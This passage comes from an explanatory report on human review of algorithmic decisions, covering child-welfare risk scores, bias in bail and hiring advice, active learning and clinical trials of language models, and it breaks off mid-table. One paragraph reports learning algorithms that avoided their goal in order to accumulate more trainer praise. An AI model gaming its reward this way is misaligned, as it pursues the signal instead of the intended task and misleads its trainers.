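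To explain such results, we need to know whether the algorithm's errors differ between groups, whether people correct those errors, and whether people apply the advice equally to everyone. Reviewers can reach fair decisions from a biased score by correcting it, but they can also make decisions unfair by overriding a fair score mainly for one group.

Suppose a score would send investigators to 60% of families in group A and 50% in group B. Reviewers add some families and remove others, and the difference between the two is their net change. Then

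final gap = score's gap + net change for group A − net change for group B

If reviewers reduce the rate by 10 percentage points for group A and by 5 for group B, the gap falls from 10 points to 5. The formula can't show whether they removed the right families.

### The Allegheny screening score

When Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives a call alleging child abuse or neglect, staff decide whether to *screen in* the call, which means sending an investigator. Since August 2016 they have used a risk score, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help them decide. Its first version used county records of the family's contact with child welfare, criminal justice, mental health and addiction services, and public assistance.

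The tool combined two models. One estimated the chance that the county would place a child in foster care within two years if it screened in the call, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the call out. Each model scored every child on the call from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which a caseworker gathers information, recommends what to do and then runs the tool. A supervisor reviews the report and the score and makes the final decision. A foster-care score of 18 or more adds the label "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor can still screen out the call.

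It is hard to tell whether the score's errors differ by race, because both models predict other people's decisions. The county decides on foster care, and teachers, police officers and others decide whether to make a new report. If they are quicker to report black families for the same behaviour, the records will overstate those families' risk. The models also have more records on families who have used public services.

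### Catching scores that were wrong

For more than a year, a software fault wrongly set some of the score's inputs to zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study whether staff corrected the tool's errors. They compared the scores staff saw with the scores staff should have seen, using data on 11,802 calls up to December 2017.

Staff often acted on risks that the displayed score understated. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these choices. Of those investigated, the county opened a case for more than half of the group with understated scores and 15% of the others.

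Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They screened in 57% of the cases that wrongly carried the mandatory label, not far below the 66% for all cases with that label. Among lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff discounted inflated ones. This matters for fairness because a group whose scores are too high will face needless investigations unless staff override the scores.

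Staff may not have realised that any score was wrong, but they could still look up the original records and consider what the caller had said, and they had learned to do the job without a score. The fault was easier to correct than bias would be, because the right information was still in the files. If the files exaggerate one group's risk, rechecking them may only confirm the mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found little sign that staff applied the advice unequally. After the tool was introduced, staff screened in 71% of the cases that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58% of similar cases before. The increase was slightly larger for white children than for black children, and the rate did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, applied bail recommendations differently depending on the defendant's race.

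### How much of the racial gap did workers remove?

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that screens in every child with a score of 15 or more. They first reported that workers had reduced the gap between black and white children from 20 percentage points to 9. The county sent them corrected data in April 2022, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

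| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

Workers screened in 17.7 percentage points fewer black children and 6.9 points fewer white children than the tool alone would have, which accounts for the smaller gap. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the researchers, gives an example that suggests how this could happen. One worker checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and ignored a ten-year-old prison sentence as irrelevant. If black families have more such old records, ignoring them would narrow the gap even if the worker never thought about race.

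The comparison is weakened because the hypothetical rule would screen in more children than workers did, 58% versus about 47% in the corrected data, although a press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center described the two rates as comparable. The rule's higher rate could explain some of the difference in the gap.

In the published counts, the mandatory label covers 26% of children, with a racial gap of 11.7 points. Linear interpolation between that gap and the 17.9-point gap at 58% gives an estimated gap of about 16 points at the workers' own rate. The threshold therefore seems to explain only a small part of the difference, although the estimate is rough because the mandatory label uses only the foster-care model.

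A more basic objection is that the county never let the tool decide alone. In 2016 workers began to see a score, so the bottom two rows of the table are more useful for judging the tool's introduction. The gap fell by only 0.7 points, and more than half of that came from a higher rate for white children. Workers prevented the tool from widening the gap, but workers using the tool did little to narrow the existing gap.

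*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) makes this second comparison. In a 2024 draft, Rittenhouse and colleagues called human decision-making the "relevant counterfactual". They compare changes over time between groups, which helps separate the tool's effect from other trends. In a 2023 draft, they reported that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening, in opening cases and in removing children from home. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

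A smaller gap isn't always an improvement for families. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, a campaign group, complained on its blog that disparities in opened cases had fallen partly because the county opened more cases on white children (NCCPR, 2019). Whether that was good depends on whether those children needed help.

Poor measures of accuracy make this question hard to settle. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers using the tool were right for 46.5%, judged by the outcomes the tool predicts. The corrected figures are 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers, which reverses the order. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They add that workers are not trying to predict those outcomes, and that an investigation can itself affect whether a child enters foster care.

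### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five child-protection workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random half of the 4,681 children, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care. Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure harm to children, so their results don't depend on the agency's own decisions.

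The score summarised the family's history but left out the new allegation, so the team always had information that the algorithm lacked. Managers had trained workers not to decide from the score alone. Workers consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

Children whose teams could see the score had fewer later hospital visits of the kinds associated with abuse or neglect. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children, although chance could produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. The main measure, which combined six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just statistically significant.

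The teams achieved this without investigating more families or choosing more children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Among children with the top score whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams did not have the score and only 0.1 above average when they did. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led teams to talk more about custody, siblings and recent changes in the family.

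The results on race are encouraging but uncertain. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate black children with below-average risk scores than other children with similarly low scores. With the score, the two rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

Grimon and Mills also estimated that the score reduced racial, ethnic, sex and income differences in harm by 50% to 80%. In earlier drafts they reported these reductions as highly significant, but they had made a mistake in using the statistical software. After the correction, the data are compatible with no reduction.

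The researchers then simulated an algorithm that would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. It would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score. For all four characteristics, its estimated gaps were larger than those of workers with the score. Under realistic assumptions, workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm on harm to children, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore supports human review more strongly for its effect on who gets investigated than for its effect on how many children are harmed.

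### Using the same score unequally

People can also introduce unfairness in how they use a score. In Green and Chen's first bail experiment, participants were more likely to raise their prediction above the score for black defendants and to lower it for white ones, a pattern Green and Chen called "disparate interactions".

| Prediction compared with the score | Black defendants | White defendants |
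|---|---|---|
| Higher | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Same | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Participants were 36.4% more likely to deviate upwards from the algorithm's score for black defendants than for white defendants, and 21.5% less likely to deviate downwards. On average, though, their predictions were only 2.4 percentage points above the score for black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants.

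Race itself had no significant effect on these deviations once Green and Chen controlled for previous arrests, convictions, missed court dates and similar facts. Black defendants in the data had more of these on average, and participants reacted to them even though the score already took them into account. Suppose 60% of black defendants and 40% of white defendants have missed court before, and people add 10 points to the score whenever they see this. The average gap in predicted risk grows by 2 points, even though nobody has considered race.

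But double-counting doesn't explain everything. When the score was higher than people's unaided prediction, its influence on them (0 if they ignored it, 1 if they adopted it) was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, and race was still a significant factor after the researchers accounted for criminal history. When the score was lower, its influence was almost the same for both races.

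This kind of bias can appear even when neither the person nor the score is biased on its own. Suppose that, without the score, people would predict a 30% risk for both a black and a white defendant, and the score gives both 40%. With the influences above, people who see the score would predict 36.8% for the black defendant and 35.4% for the white one.

In a second set of experiments, Green and Chen found disparate interactions in both bail and loan predictions, however they presented the score. But the participants were laypeople, and the Allegheny workers did not show the same pattern. Training, access to fuller records or the need for a supervisor's approval might explain the difference.

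### Following biased advice on hiring and lending

In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research group, concludes in its summary of the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

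One likely reason is that a person can rarely see discrimination in a single case. Suppose an AI recommends 60% of qualified men and 50% of equally qualified women. A manager who reviews 20 of each would see it recommend about 12 men and 10 women, a difference that a fair system would often produce by chance. Over 1,000 of each, it would recommend about 600 men and 500 women, a difference that a fair system would almost never produce. The firm can detect the problem from its records even if no individual reviewer could.

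Biased advice can also sway people who show no bias when deciding alone, so they may fail to correct it. In 2025, researchers at the University of Washington gave people hiring recommendations from a racially biased AI. According to a summary in *BiasLab* (2026), a paper about measuring bias in language models, people chose the candidates the AI favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI advice, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

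### When review narrows a gap and when it widens one

If people give an algorithm the same weight w for every group, the result is a simple blend:

final gap = w × algorithm's gap + (1 − w) × people's own gap

Human review narrows an algorithm's gap between groups only if the reviewers' own gap is smaller and they give their own judgement some weight. Both conditions seem to have held in Allegheny County. In the University of Washington experiment, people's own choices showed no gap, but at worst they gave their own judgement very little weight.

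Unequal weights can make the final gap larger than either the person's or the algorithm's, as in the example of the two defendants. They can also make it smaller than either, if people rely on the score most where their own judgement is least fair. The Colorado teams may have done this when low scores led them to investigate fewer black children. Skill at using private information may help too, since the bail judges who beat their algorithm on accuracy were also more likely to beat it on fairness.

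Reviewers are therefore most likely to narrow a gap between groups when they know facts about a family or applicant that show why the score is misleading. They are likely to preserve the gap when the bias is visible only across many cases, and to widen it when they give extra weight to facts the score has already counted. An agency can find out which is happening by recording reviewers' judgements before they see the score and their final decisions afterwards, then comparing both with the score's recommendations for each group.

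The comparison would need repeating as staff change. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. The study found no evidence that this pattern differed by the child's race. But if new staff give the score more weight, then under the blend formula the final gap will move closer to the one the algorithm would produce alone.

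## When does interactive correction by people improve a model?

In interactive machine learning, unlike most of the arrangements described so far, a person's correction of one decision also becomes training data, so it can change every later decision the model makes. People with no technical training have built working models this way in a few rounds of correction. Many projects try to save effort by letting the model choose which cases people label, but in many tests this has done little better than choosing cases at random.

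### Painting corrections onto a picture

Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, described the basic loop in *Interactive machine learning* (2003). Their tool, Crayons, was for designers who wanted a program to respond to a camera, for instance by following a hand. Knox, in *Interactive Machine Learning*, a set of course slides, reproduces their example:

1. The designer paints a little skin and a little background on a photograph.
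2. Crayons trains a classifier on those pixels and shows its prediction for the whole picture.
3. The designer sees that the classifier has mistaken much of the hand for background, and paints more skin there.
4. The retrained classifier finds most of the hand but also mistakes some background for skin, so the designer corrects that too.

The next classifier was good enough to use. Training had to be fast because the designer was waiting for the result, whereas in ordinary machine learning it could take days. Designers typically painted only about 100,000 of the roughly 1.5 million pixels in twenty pictures because they concentrated on the classifier's mistakes.

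Crayons suits interactive correction unusually well because the designer can see every error at a glance and knows the right answer for every pixel. A benefits officer who corrects a fraud model can't spot every error this way and doesn't know the right answer for every case.

### How people behave as teachers

Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), in *Power to the People*, reviewed studies of people training machine-learning systems interactively. Designers of learning algorithms often treat the person as an *oracle*, a source of correct answers that never tires. In one study, people taught a robot that constantly asked them questions. The robot learned quickly, but the teachers found the questions annoying, and some said they lost track of what they were teaching. When people could control the timing of the questions, the robot learned just as fast and they liked it better.

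People also tend to give more praise than criticism, which can produce the wrong behavior in an algorithm that adds up rewards over time. Suppose someone trains a simulated frog to reach water, giving it an average of half a point per move, and the game ends when the frog gets there. A frog that arrives after 10 moves earns 5 points, while one that wanders for 100 moves earns 50. Amershi and colleagues describe experiments in which many algorithms learned to avoid the goal for this reason. The researchers who found the problem then designed an algorithm that could handle it.

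Training a model can also change the person who trains it. A professional cellist who was training a system to recognise her bowing found that her technique was less precise than she had thought.

### Letting the model choose the cases

Crayons gave no guidance on which pixels to paint or when to stop, as the thesis *Guided Interactive Machine Learning* points out. In *active learning*, the model selects the cases for people to label. The commonest method is *uncertainty sampling*, which selects the cases where the model's prediction is least certain. A standard measure is entropy:

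uncertainty = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

where pⱼ is the model's probability for label j. With two possible labels, the result is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives each label a 50% chance. Suppose a firm is training a model to recognise positive customer reviews, and has time to label two of these five:

| Review | Probability that it is positive | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 0.19 |
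| B | 81% | 0.70 |
| C | 55% | 0.99 |
| D | 30% | 0.88 |
| E | 6% | 0.33 |

The system sends C and D to a person to label, adds the labels to its training data and retrains. It then recalculates the probabilities for the remaining reviews. If B's probability has fallen from 81% to 60%, B will be near the top of the list for the next round.

Choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In an ideal case, 1,000 loan applications are sorted by income, and everyone above some unknown cut-off repays while everyone below it defaults. Labelling the middle application shows which half contains the cut-off, and repeating this on the remaining half finds it exactly within ten labels. Labelling 100 applications chosen at random would still leave about 20 whose outcome was unclear.

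Real data are messier, and the same method can then waste labels or miss important errors:

- **Outliers.** Review C may be uncertain because it is a garbled string of characters. Labelling it teaches the model nothing about normal reviews.
- **Noisy labellers.** Review D may be hard for people as well as for the model. In the loan example, one wrong label at the first check would send the search to the wrong half for good.
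- **A skewed sample.** The training set fills up with borderline reviews, so it no longer resembles the reviews the firm will receive.
- **Confident errors.** Review A may read "Brilliant, it broke on the first day." The model is almost sure that it is positive, so the system won't send it to a person.

Confident errors are especially likely at the start, when the model has seen few examples. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of work on identifying species from recordings and images, notes that active learning can do only as well as random selection at this stage, or worse. The same can happen when the system selects large batches, which may contain many similar cases, or when the data change.

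### Do the savings hold up?

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested active learning, in which the model selects the texts to be labelled. They used three kinds of model and four sets of texts, such as film reviews and questions. They hid the existing labels, revealed them only for the texts each model selected, and compared the result with training on the same number of random texts. Active learning was more accurate in 60.9% of the comparisons. At least one selection method beat random choice for 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size, but people running a real project have to choose a method before they know which one will work.

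Checking whether a method for choosing examples to label beats random selection would require labelling a fairly large random sample, which would use up much of the effort the method saves. Early success isn't enough evidence either, because Lowell and colleagues found that a method could do better than random selection at first and worse later.

Results were worse when the researchers reused the labels to train a different kind of model. Actively chosen texts beat random ones in only 37.5% of those comparisons. For example, one neural network could tell opinions from factual statements with 86.7% accuracy after training on random sentences. Its accuracy was 87.6% with sentences it had selected itself, but 85.8% with sentences selected by another type of network. Apparently, the two models found different sentences difficult to classify. This matters because an organisation may keep expensive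 labels for years while it replaces the model several times.

Active learning did better at finding the names of people, places and organisations in text, where it consistently beat random selection, even when the labels were used to train a different model. Active learning can therefore help, but its benefits are hard to predict.

Later studies of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, found the same problem in milder form. In *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022), performance fell when one family of model selected the data and another learned from it, but not when the selector was a smaller model trained to imitate the final one. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that reusing data selected by a different model worked in some cases and failed in others, though its researchers consider it generally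 reasonable between transformers. An organisation that expects to change models can reduce the risk by staying within one family, but it may not know which family it will want in five years.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Studies of active learning have long contradicted one another, and Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*. They ran active learning on 92 datasets with about 4.6 million combinations of settings, such as the selection method and the number of cases per round. The ranking of the methods varied widely between small samples of these combinations and became dependable only with about 4,000 combinations. Even two programs meant to implement the same method could give quite different results. A single comparison on a few datasets is therefore weak evidence for or against any method.

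Language models can now supply the labels too. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. They compared labels from paid crowdworkers with labels from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The table gives results for one of their four classifiers, measured by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

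| Training labels | Number | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, comments chosen at random | 530 | $44 | 0.68 |
| People, comments chosen by uncertainty | 530 | $44 | 0.70 |
| People, all available comments | 3,800 | $316 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2, all available comments | 24,774 | $28 | 0.77 |

With human labels, uncertainty sampling helped this classifier more than the other three, where it gained between 0.002 and 0.019 over random selection. With GPT-5.2's labels, the effect ranged from a gain of 0.019 to a loss of 0.026. None of the other three selection methods reliably beat random selection either. An earlier language model had already removed comments that were not about immigration. This left less for active learning to do, so it might help more with unfiltered comments.

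Labelling everything with GPT-5.2 saved more. Its 24,774 labels gave better results than 3,800 human ones on three of the four classifiers, at about a tenth of the cost. But the classifiers trained on them were more confident when they were wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their errors came with a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Moderators who review only the comments a classifier is unsure about will therefore see fewer of its mistakes. Hakimi and colleagues still needed people to label the test data so they could check whether GPT-5.2's labels were accurate.

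Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters to give better answers. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, an AI judge picked the better of two, and training made the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. They compared choosing pairs of answers at random with an active method that favoured prompts on which the model was uncertain.

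The active method rarely produced better answers than random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did protect one small model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed when it was trained on random pairs for harmlessness. Oh and colleagues suggest that pretraining already gives a model so much knowledge that even random examples are informative enough. They tested only one active method, and much larger models may behave differently.

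Some recent results are more favourable. *From Human Annotation to Automation* (2025) found that active learning reduced the number of labels needed to classify the sentiment of Arabic texts. Labels from language models often worked about as well as human ones, but on one dataset training on human labels gave 83% accuracy, compared with 75% for the language model's labels, though there were somewhat more human labels. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) reports that combining several small language models gave results comparable to human labelling, while single models were less reliable.

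Active learning also beat random selection at finding good solutions to software engineering problems in *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (2025). A few dozen labels were enough to search thousands of options. However, finding one good option is easier than training a classifier that has to be right about every new case.

Overall, the newer tests support Lowell and colleagues' main conclusion that active learning helps sometimes but not reliably. Cheap labels from language models have also reduced how much it can save.

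### What practitioners report

Most of these tests simulated the person by revealing existing labels. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) instead surveyed 144 people who work on language technology, 33 of whom described a recent active learning project with human annotators. These 33 considered 91% of the projects successful but said active learning had been effective in 67%, which suggests that some projects succeeded for other reasons, such as having more labelled data.

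Respondents who had been disappointed by active learning most often blamed unsuitable tools and the work of setting it up. Some mentioned skewed samples or data that suited only one model. Still, 28 of the 33 would use it again. These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers invited many people who had published on active learning, and few projects would have compared it with random sampling to measure what they had saved.

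### Corrections richer than labels

A label marks a model's prediction as wrong without explaining why. Amershi and colleagues describe a study in which people saw explanations of how a program had sorted emails and could suggest any correction they liked. Many of their roughly 500 suggestions went beyond labels. For example, people suggested that the program look at a different feature of the email or give a word more weight.

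A later system let people make such changes directly. If it filed a job application under "news", the user could ask why and see a bar chart of the evidence. The chart might show that the system associated the word "job" more with news than with résumés, and the user could drag the bars to reverse this. One such correction can affect every email that contains the word, whereas a label gives the model information about only one email.

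Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate this way, but all of them ran into difficulties. They struggled to choose among thousands of words, and didn't understand why changing one word altered the predictions for seemingly unrelated emails. Correcting features therefore suits models with a few meaningful inputs. In a large neural network, a person may have nothing comparable to adjust.

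### Giving feedback can lower trust

People may trust a system less after they have helped to correct it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, ran an experiment with a simulated system that detected objects in images. Participants who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it had improved in response.

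Perhaps looking for errors made them easier to remember. A follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), found the same fall in three experiments where the task had an objectively correct answer, but reports that the effect depends on how subjective the task is. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, since people who have seen a system's errors may check it more carefully. But a firm has to measure the model's accuracy to know whether corrections are working, because it can't tell by asking the people who made them. It could then show those people the result.

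### Labels that the model has already filled in

Many projects save time by filling in the model's label and asking a person to correct it. Automation bias can lead people to leave the model's errors in place, and these errors then become training data.

Showing the prediction can also improve labels. Amershi and colleagues report two studies by Rosenthal and Dey in which people sorted emails and recordings of activities. Labels were most accurate when people saw enough context and the model's prediction, but not its uncertainty. In Green and Chen's bail and loan experiments, filling in the model's answer in advance made little difference beyond showing its score. So any harm may come mainly from seeing the prediction rather than from having it filled in. Whether showing it does more harm than good depends on how often the model is right.

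Reviewers can raise the average accuracy of labels and still leave a model's own errors in its training data. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers correct half of its 100 errors without introducing any new ones. The finished labels are 95% correct, which may be better than people would manage alone. But the 50 remaining errors are all the model's own, so retraining on these labels teaches it to repeat them. Testing the original model on the same labels would also overstate its accuracy, because it would match 950 of them and appear to be 95% accurate when its true accuracy is 90%.

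### Conditions for useful corrections

Corrections help only if the people making them know the right answer, and how a project asks can matter as much as whom it asks. In a pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked people a single question about whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, and agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively, agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale. Agreement still varied by topic, with pairs of labellers agreeing on over 90% of comments about clear-cut topics but only 56% to 69% of those about the most contested ones. A project that sends its hardest cases to people should probably collect several labels for each.

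People also need to see what their corrections do. Amershi and colleagues describe CueFlik, a tool for training image classifiers. It showed users the pictures that best and worst matched what they were teaching, and users trained better models with this display than with a ranking of all the pictures. When the designers added a history of earlier models and an undo button, users trained even better models in the same amount of time. Without undo, a correction that makes the model worse may stay in the training data.

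Checking whether the model has improved requires a separate set of test cases, chosen at random and labelled by people who haven't seen the model's predictions. A fairly small set can show whether the model is good enough to use. If the model is right on 80% of 400 random cases, its true accuracy is probably within about 4 percentage points of that. But the gains from active learning are often only 1 or 2 points, so 400 cases would be too few to show whether it had worked better than random selection.

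The hardest condition to meet is that the corrections represent the cases the model will face later. People correct only the errors they notice. For example, email users report spam that reaches their inbox but seldom search the spam folder for genuine messages. A filter that learns only from their reports gets many examples of missed spam and few of wrongly blocked mail, so it may become too strict. A lender that retrains its model on repayments has a similar gap, known as the selective labels problem, because it learns only whether the applicants it approved repaid. To fill these gaps, the email provider could ask users to check a few random messages from the spam folder each month, but the lender would have to approve some applicants its model would refuse.

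## Do experimental results hold in deployment and over time?

Experimental results only partly carry over to workplaces, and researchers know much less about what happens after months of use. In Kenyan clinics, a language model that flagged possible mistakes improved clinicians' written diagnoses and treatment plans, but a randomised trial did not find a significant benefit to patients. In Poland, after doctors began using AI to look for growths in the bowel, they found fewer when working without it than they had before, although other changes at the clinics could explain some or all of the drop.

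Most trials are short and take place outside real workplaces. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials from papers published since 2023. About 75% took place in a laboratory or used written cases. In the median trial, each person made 28 decisions. Only 51 trials examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with repeated use or lasted after people lost access to it. These counts are approximate because an AI tool searched for and screened the studies and extracted the data, which one researcher then corrected.

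### How an experiment differs from a workplace

Many of the experiments on bail, loans and forecasting tested laypeople. The general problem seems to affect professionals too. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, and the shortfall was the same for experts and non-experts. But narrower findings may not carry over to professionals. For example, the racial pattern in how Green and Chen's participants used risk scores did not appear among Allegheny County's child-protection workers. Experiments with laypeople can therefore reveal a possible problem, but they are a poor guide to how large it will be among trained staff.

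Experimenters also tend to give the person and the algorithm the same information. At work, people often have useful facts that the algorithm lacks, such as the patient histories that made radiologists more accurate or the new allegations that Colorado's risk score left out. In this respect, experiments probably underestimate what people can add.

Participants in experiments rarely face serious consequences for a mistake. Paying people for accuracy had mixed results in the maze and chest X-ray experiments, so it isn't clear that higher stakes would make professionals more careful. Real consequences can also change people's goals. Kentucky's judges may have acted partly to protect themselves from blame, and participants wouldn't have that motive in an experiment where no one would blame them.

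Experiments also often use machines with error rates that most organisations would not accept in deployment, because researchers need enough errors to study and often add them. The AI in the heart-sound experiment was wrong on half of the recordings overall, and the trial in Pakistan planted errors in half of the cases that one group of doctors received.

Finally, the model in an experiment is often out of date by the time the results appear. An older model makes more mistakes, which gives people more to correct. In the fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol would nearly eliminate the gain from passing statements to people.

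### Why rare errors matter

Human review can look useful in an experiment with many machine errors and still do harm in a workplace where errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 decisions, catches 60% of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct answers. If the machine is wrong in 1% of cases, the reviewer fixes 60 of its 100 errors but overrides 99 of its 9,900 correct answers. The final decisions then contain 39 more errors than the machine made alone. The table shows results for the same reviewer with more and less accurate machines.

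| Machine's error rate | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 80 | +1,120 |
| 5% | 300 | 95 | +205 |
| 1% | 60 | 99 | −39 |
| 0.1% | 6 | 100 | −94 |

If e is the machine's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of correct answers she spoils, then

change in correct decisions = number of cases × [e × c − (1 − e) × f]

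Review improves accuracy only if e is greater than f ÷ (c + f), which is about 1.6% for this reviewer. With a machine that is wrong in 0.1% of cases, her review would lower accuracy if she changed more than about 6 of every 10,000 correct answers to wrong ones.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer behaves the same way however rare errors are, which is unlikely. Someone who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to look for one, so she may catch fewer than 60%. She may also come to trust the machine and override fewer of its correct answers. Rates measured in an experiment with frequent errors therefore may not apply in a workplace where errors are rare.

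Review can still be worthwhile if the errors it fixes are more harmful than those it introduces. With a 1% error rate, each error the reviewer fixes would have to be more than 1.65 times as harmful as each one she introduces. An organisation could also ask a second person to confirm every override. If that person approves 90% of the helpful overrides and 20% of the harmful ones, the two reviewers fix 54 errors and introduce about 20. The second person would check only 159 of the 10,000 cases.

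### Doctors using GPT-4 on written cases

Medical trials of language models show how results can change between a test and a clinic. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. A random half could use OpenAI's language model GPT-4 along with their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference service UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources.

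For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 by itself.

| Who answered | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
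| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

Physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than physicians without it, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored significantly higher than the physicians without it. The trial therefore found no clear augmentation, and the physicians with GPT-4 fell well short of complementarity.

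Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts. The researchers had developed the prompt for GPT-4 alone over several attempts, while eight of the 50 physicians had never used a language model before. Physicians may also have held on to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test any of these explanations. The marking scheme may have helped the model too, because it gave credit for listing many findings, which takes a physician time.

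The written cases also gave the model an advantage it wouldn't have in a clinic, because clinicians had already questioned and examined each patient and summarised the relevant facts. Goh and colleagues warn that their results do not support letting a language model diagnose patients without a physician.

The benefit seems to depend on the task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial at the same three institutions in which 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about managing a patient's care. Those with GPT-4 scored between 6 and 7 points higher than those with only conventional resources. Another follow-up, *From Tool to Teammate*, addressed poor prompts by giving clinicians a customised GPT-4 with built-in instructions for working together on a diagnosis.

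### A language model in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a *clinical officer*, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. In early 2024 it introduced AI Consult, which let these clinicians ask a language model for comments on a visit. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, so Penda built a second version that checks the notes automatically whenever a clinician finishes a section.

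The new version, which uses GPT-4o, shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can leave the decision unchanged. Clinicians therefore form their own view first, as in the experiments where people answered before they saw the advice.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Physicians who did not know about the tool then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply these error rates:

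| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
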